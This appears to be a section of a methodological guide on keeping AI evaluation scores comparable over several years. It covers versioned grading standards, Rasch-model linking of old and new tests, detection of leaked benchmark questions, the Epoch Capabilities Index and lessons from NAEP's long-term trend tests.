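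If the team changes what counts as a good report, it should publish a new version of the standard with a date, a list of changes and the reasons for them. It also needs an overlap, which is a set of reports that raters grade under both versions. The order of work matters:

1. Raters finish the quarter's 100 reports under version 1, along with some older reports that cover a wider range of quality.
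2. The team trains them on version 2, with new graded examples wherever the old ones no longer fit.
3. Raters grade the same reports again under version 2, without seeing their earlier grades.
4. The team publishes both results for that quarter and marks the break on its graph.

Raters should do the version 1 grading before they are trained on version 2, because it is hard to ignore a rule after learning it. Suppose 82% of the quarter's reports pass under version 1 and 76% under version 2. If 79% of the next quarter's reports pass under version 2, the assistant has improved by three points. Without the overlap, the only comparison would be between 82% and 79%, and the assistant would seem to have got three points worse.

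Minor clarifications don't need this much work. If an edit wouldn't change any grade the team has already given, the team can record it as version 1.1.

### A three-year schedule

| When | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Before the first quarter | Pilots the rubric, chooses about 16 boundary examples, fixes version 1, trains raters and tests them |
| Every quarter | Tests raters again, grades 100 new reports, double-grades 25 at random, gives every rater the same 10 hidden controls, records rulings and keeps AI verdicts hidden |
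| Every quarter in years two and three | Mixes in 25 randomly chosen first-year reports for blind re-grading |
| When a rater leaves | Has the old and new raters grade the same 50 reports, and the new rater also grade some from the first quarter |
| At the end of each year | Reviews the examples and controls, and from year two calculates any drift since year one |
| When the standard changes | Issues a dated version and grades an overlap under both versions |

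In the second and third years, the regular checks add 100 second grades, 120 control grades and 100 re-grades of old reports to the 400 grades for new reports, so the raters do 80% more grading. A team that can't do all of this should cut the re-grades last, because they are the only regular check that compares today's grading with the first year's.

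## Comparing scores when the test itself has to change

Re-grading old reports can show that the raters have kept to the same standard, but the research assistant's pass rate can still fall if the questions get harder. A fixed test doesn't stay useful for long, so evaluators can't solve this simply by asking the same questions every year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models all score close to the maximum. A saturated benchmark can't measure further progress. Land and Bikel had to leave out 1,685 of their 20,986 questions because every generative model gave the same answer, usually the right one.

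Test questions also leak into training data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a study of MMLU in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options 57% of the time, which suggests the test was in its training data. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a paper sceptical of AI, cites an audit of a well-known coding benchmark that found models from several developers could reproduce some reference solutions without searching for them.

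Tasks also go out of date. Haertel (2016) recalls in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* that the goals for the first national mathematics test in the United States, published in 1970, included slide-rule computation. For the reports team, the right answer to a question about a pending law may change within months.

The team could write several hundred questions at the start, keep them secret and draw a random set each quarter. The sets would be equally hard on average, so their scores would be comparable without adjustment. This would help against leaks, but the questions would still become too easy or outdated.

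### Linking two tests

The alternative is to change the test gradually and use whatever the old and new versions share to put their scores on one scale. Testing researchers call this linking.

The Rasch model, which can separate a rater's severity from the quality of a report, can also separate the difficulty of a question from the ability of the system that answers it. The chance of a correct answer is

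P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

where θ is the system's ability and b is the question's difficulty. A system has a 50% chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73% chance on one that is a unit easier.

As with raters, only the difference between θ and b matters, so whoever fits the model has to choose where zero is. Land and Bikel set zero at the average ability of their models. If a team reset zero this way every year, the average would always be zero, however much the systems improved.

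Using some of the same questions in both tests solves this problem. Suppose the team carries 30 old questions over into the new test and fits the model to each year's results separately.

1. On the old scale, the common questions have an average difficulty of −0.2.
2. On the new scale, the same questions average +0.1.
3. If the questions haven't changed, the difference of 0.3 comes from where the two scales put zero. The team therefore subtracts 0.3 from every ability and difficulty on the new scale.
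4. A system with an ability of 1.0 on the new scale has an ability of 0.7 on the old one.

If last year's best system had an ability of 0.4, the new one is 0.3 units better. On a question of difficulty 0, it has a 67% chance of success instead of 60%.

Some statistical models also let questions differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones. The two scales can then have different units as well as different zeros, so the team has to rescale one to fit the other, for instance by matching the spread of the common questions' difficulties.

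A link needs plenty of common questions. If the changes in their difficulty have a standard deviation of 0.3, 30 questions give the adjustment to within about 0.11, and 10 to within about 0.19. *IRT Equating using mirt*, a guide to these methods, warns that estimates from 10 common questions and 500 test-takers can be rather noisy, and few AI evaluations test close to 500 systems. Errors also build up from one link to the next, as they do when raters hand over to each other.

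### Using old models as the link

Models can also link the two tests, instead of questions. The team runs some old models on the new test and compares their average ability on the two scales. If the average is 0.5 on the old scale and 0.8 on the new one, the adjustment is again 0.3. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to combine sets of questions that had been analysed separately. It worked because all of the more than 3,000 models had answered every question.

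This method is less reliable with people, who learn between tests. *Diagnosing Noisy Anchors*, a note on school-style testing, points out that people's abilities are generally less stable than the difficulty of questions. With AI, the questions are often less stable, because they may leak, while a stored model does not change between tests. The old models need to be run with the same prompts and tools as before. They also need to be good enough to answer some of the new questions, because if they all score zero, the team learns only that the new test is hard.

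A team with one assistant has too few test-takers to estimate the difficulty of each question, but it can still run old versions of the assistant on the new questions. Suppose last year's version passed 70% of last year's questions, and this year's version passes 75% of this year's. If last year's version passes only 60% of this year's questions, the assistant has improved by 15 points on them, not 5. With 100 questions, the margin of error on that improvement is about 13 points, or less if both versions tend to fail the same questions.

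### When common questions have leaked

Linking scores through common questions assumes that the questions themselves haven't become easier or harder. A leaked question breaks this assumption, because systems that have memorised its answer make it look easier than it is.

To keep the table short, suppose there are six common questions and two of them, C and E, have leaked. The leak makes each of them 1.5 units easier for the new systems, which raises a 50% chance of success to 82%.

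| Common question | Difficulty on old scale | On new scale without leak | On new scale with leak | Change with leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.4 | −1.2 | −1.2 | +0.2 |
| B | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| C (leaked) | −0.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| E (leaked) | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| F | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | +0.3 |
| Average | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

With the leak, the common questions average −0.4 on the new scale, so the team adds 0.2 instead of subtracting 0.3. The system with an ability of 1.0 now gets 1.2 on the old scale instead of 0.7, and its improvement over last year's best system appears to be 0.8 instead of 0.3. The wrong adjustment applies to every system on the new test, including any that never saw the leaked answers.

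The team can find the problem by checking each question separately. Four questions moved up by 0.2 to 0.4, while C and E moved down by more than a unit. If the team drops C and E, the other four give an adjustment of about 0.28, and the system's estimated ability is again about 0.7. Using the median change instead of the average would have given an ability of 0.8, even with the leaked questions included.

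An unusual change doesn't prove that a question has leaked, because the facts behind the question may have changed, or developers may have improved their systems at that kind of task. Somebody should read the question before removing it. The team should also decide in advance how large a change counts as suspicious, so that it isn't tempted to keep the questions that make its results look better.

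This check works only if most of the questions are sound. If all six had leaked and become 1.5 units easier, they would have moved together, so none would have stood out. The team would have credited every system with 1.5 units of progress that never happened. The team can detect this with old models, because a model trained before the leak can't have memorised the answers. If the team estimates an adjustment of +1.2 from the common questions but −0.3 from the old models, the questions have probably leaked.

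The team can also look for individual systems that have seen the answers. Land and Bikel estimated each model's ability separately on different groups of questions, holding the questions' difficulties fixed. A system that does much better on the old common questions than on new, secret ones is worth investigating.

### Fixed parameter calibration

When a team adds questions, it could fit the model again to all its results, old and new. But this can change the old values, so a system with a published ability of 0.7 might drop to 0.6 although nobody has retested it. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains*, tested an alternative from educational testing called fixed parameter calibration:

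1. A group of reference models answers the first set of questions, and a statistical model estimates the difficulty of each question and how well it separates strong models from weak ones.
2. The researchers group similar questions together and choose one from each group as an anchor.
3. When they add a new set, they estimate the values of its questions while holding the values of all existing anchors fixed. They then choose anchors from the new set too.
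4. A new model answers only the anchors, and the researchers use its answers to predict its score on everything else.

The experiments covered six well-known benchmarks with 395 models, and the 57 subjects of MMLU with 428 models. With 100 anchors from each set, predictions were typically within 2 to 3 percentage points of the full score, and the errors stayed stable as the number of sets grew.

Other methods were nearly as accurate. On the six benchmarks, this method's rank correlation with the full results was 0.94, compared with 0.91 for an average of 100 random questions. With 25 questions, the figures were 0.88 and 0.82. The main benefit for a long project is therefore that old scores don't change. The gain in accuracy matters mostly when a team can run only a few questions.

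Predictions were much worse when Habba and colleagues chose as anchors the questions that best separated strong models from weak ones, because those questions covered only a narrow range of difficulty. A project should choose anchors that range from easy to hard.

The method also needs many reference models. On the six benchmarks, results were unstable with 25 models, and predictions became reliable only with about 100. The researchers also simulated the passage of time by adding existing benchmarks in random order, which doesn't test what happens when an anchor leaks after a few years. The anchor's difficulty would stay at its old value, so a model that had memorised the answers would be rated as more able than it is.

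Anchors may last for a while, since Li, Tang and colleagues found that values estimated from some models carried over reasonably well to newer ones. But *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) points out that anchors measure a model poorly if its ability is outside the range they cover. The paper proposes generating new questions near the limit of that model's ability and placing them on the existing scale.

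### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Many developers publish only a total score for each benchmark, so Epoch AI links whole benchmarks instead of individual questions in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

Benchmarks can be linked through models that have been scored on several of them. If the same models score 90% on one benchmark and 30% on another, the second is harder. Not every model needs a score on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues' original version of this method used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

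Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI fixes the scale's zero and unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% contains little information. It also rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and allows for known errors in the answer keys.

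Averaging percentages from different benchmarks can mislead because their slopes (α) can differ. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult on this scale, but a model that rises from 140 to 150 should gain 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

The index seems fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues removed benchmarks at random 100 times, their median estimate of the best models' annual progress was 0.54 units on their original scale, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64. *Messier* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to AI agents' results on individual tasks and found a broadly similar ranking of models.

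Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers had tuned their models to particular tests. They compared benchmarks on which major developers had published results with those on which they hadn't. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress. The difference could be due to chance, but with only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could easily have missed a real effect.

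The index has weaknesses that matter for a project lasting several years. It uses average scores, so nobody can check the questions individually for leaks. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing the questions. Some scores come from other organisations, which may have tested models with different software.

Ho and colleagues think the index also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet. This makes the scale least certain for the strongest models, where accuracy matters most for tracking progress. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, so an old model's score can change, and anyone who quotes it should record the date. Epoch AI calls the work "just an early attempt" and wants better ways to ensure that models take tests under the same conditions.

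### The American long-term trend tests

NAEP, the American testing programme, has faced these problems for over fifty years. Its long-term trend tests cover students aged 9, 13 and 17, and go back to the school year 1970–71 in reading and 1972–73 in mathematics. Haertel explains that NAEP published about half of the first questions and kept the rest secret for reuse. It published more after later tests, leaving fewer of the old questions secret.

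When NAEP redesigned its tests in the 1980s, it kept a smaller version in the old format to continue measuring the trend in scores. This version kept the old procedures as well as the old questions. The three age groups still took it in different seasons, students heard the mathematics questions on a tape recording that set the pace, and science questions were mixed in with the others.

Such details soon mattered on the redesigned reading test. Between 1984 and 1986, 17-year-olds' scores fell so sharply that NAEP's staff didn't believe the result. Questions had moved to different places in the test booklets, with different questions around them. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reports that students also took the test 22 days earlier in the year and answered more questions about their backgrounds.

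A panel of experts blamed these changes for the decline, but one member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, thought that the decline was real and reflected changes in teaching, such as less phonics for young children. When NAEP tested students again in 1988, scores were back at their 1984 level. This makes Chall's explanation less likely, since teaching rarely changes and changes back so quickly.

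NAEP never fully explained the drop and left the 1986 results out of its trend. Rothman (1990), in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, quotes the lesson NAEP's analysts drew: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." For an AI evaluation, the measure includes the prompts, the tools, the time limit and the order of the questions, so a software update could shift scores as the new booklets did.

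By 2004 NAEP had to change its format because the law required accommodations for students with disabilities and those still learning English, and because some reading passages discussed outdated issues. It ran a bridge study, in which random groups of students took the old and new versions in the same year. According to NAEP's *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments*, about 28,000 students took the old version and 46,000 took the new one.

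On a 500-point scale, averages on the new version were 2 or 3 points lower at every age in both subjects. Only the 3-point difference for 9-year-olds in reading was statistically significant, and NAEP decided that the trend could continue.

These small differences are weaker evidence than they seem. NAEP's analysts had first removed the students with special arrangements and set the two averages equal, then added those students back. Setting the averages equal removed any overall effect of the new format, so the remaining differences mostly reflect the students whom the old version would have excluded. The change of format affected most groups, such as boys and girls, by similar amounts, which is more reassuring.

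### Replacing common questions

A team can avoid a large bridge study by replacing a few common questions at a time:

1. Add new candidate questions to the test, but don't count them in the score.
2. Estimate their difficulty while holding the values of the existing common questions fixed.
3. Include them again in the next test. If their difficulty has stayed the same, start using them for the link.
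4. Retire some of the old common questions, and publish them only after that.

After the 1986 failure, NAEP's analysts recommended the two rounds of testing. A team that has 30 common questions and replaces six each year keeps 24 from one year to the next and has a completely new set after five years. The new questions should cover the same range of difficulty as the old ones, with some harder ones added as systems improve.

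A test can sometimes keep a question that no longer works as it did before. In 1994, this was true of 3 of NAEP's 195 long-term reading questions. NAEP treated them as new questions and estimated their values again, so the old values no longer affected the trend.

The team should also check whether the scale depends on a few particular questions. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tracks the price of AI services after adjusting for quality, uses ten benchmarks as anchors to link older models to newer ones. To test for contamination, it fits the scale again with a different set of anchors. The reports team could split its 30 common questions into random halves and calculate the adjustment from each. If one half gives 0.45 and the other 0.15, some of the questions have probably changed.

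Storing old versions of the assistant gives the team a second way to link old and new scores that doesn't depend on shared questions. If people grade the answers, the team also has to check that its raters stay consistent, because stricter grading makes the shared questions look harder and the new systems look worse.

### What a steady scale can miss

Even a perfectly linked scale may stop measuring what people need to know. Linking can make this more likely, because new questions have to behave like the old ones. Li, Tang and colleagues removed any question whose results correlated below 0.1 with the models' total scores. This is a sensible way to find faulty questions, but it could also remove questions that test a new skill. If users start asking the research assistant to run experiments, and the systems that write the best summaries are no better than others at experiments, questions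 about experiments will fit the old scale badly.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has a gap of this kind. *R³-Bench* (2026) tests how well a model divides a limited budget among several tasks, compared with the best it could have achieved given which tasks it can solve individually. Pairs of models within 3 points of each other on the index differed by 10 to 21 percentage points on this measure, and pairs more than 4 points apart differed by 12 to 19. The index therefore did not predict this skill well among the models tested, though it might do better over a wider range of models.

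Zwick (1992) describes NAEP's dilemma of having to measure change while keeping up with new ideas about teaching and testing. NAEP responded by running two series of tests. The main tests got new content and scales in the early 1990s, while the long-term tests kept the old ones. Haertel notes that the two trends don't quite match where they overlap, so each gives a slightly different picture of American schools.

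The long-term science series ended after 1999. Its content was seriously out of date, and NAEP's governing board wasn't sure how to write comparable replacements. If its assistant's work changes, the reports team could follow the same policy by starting a second series for the new work, running both for at least a year, and ending the old one when few users still need the old kind of report.
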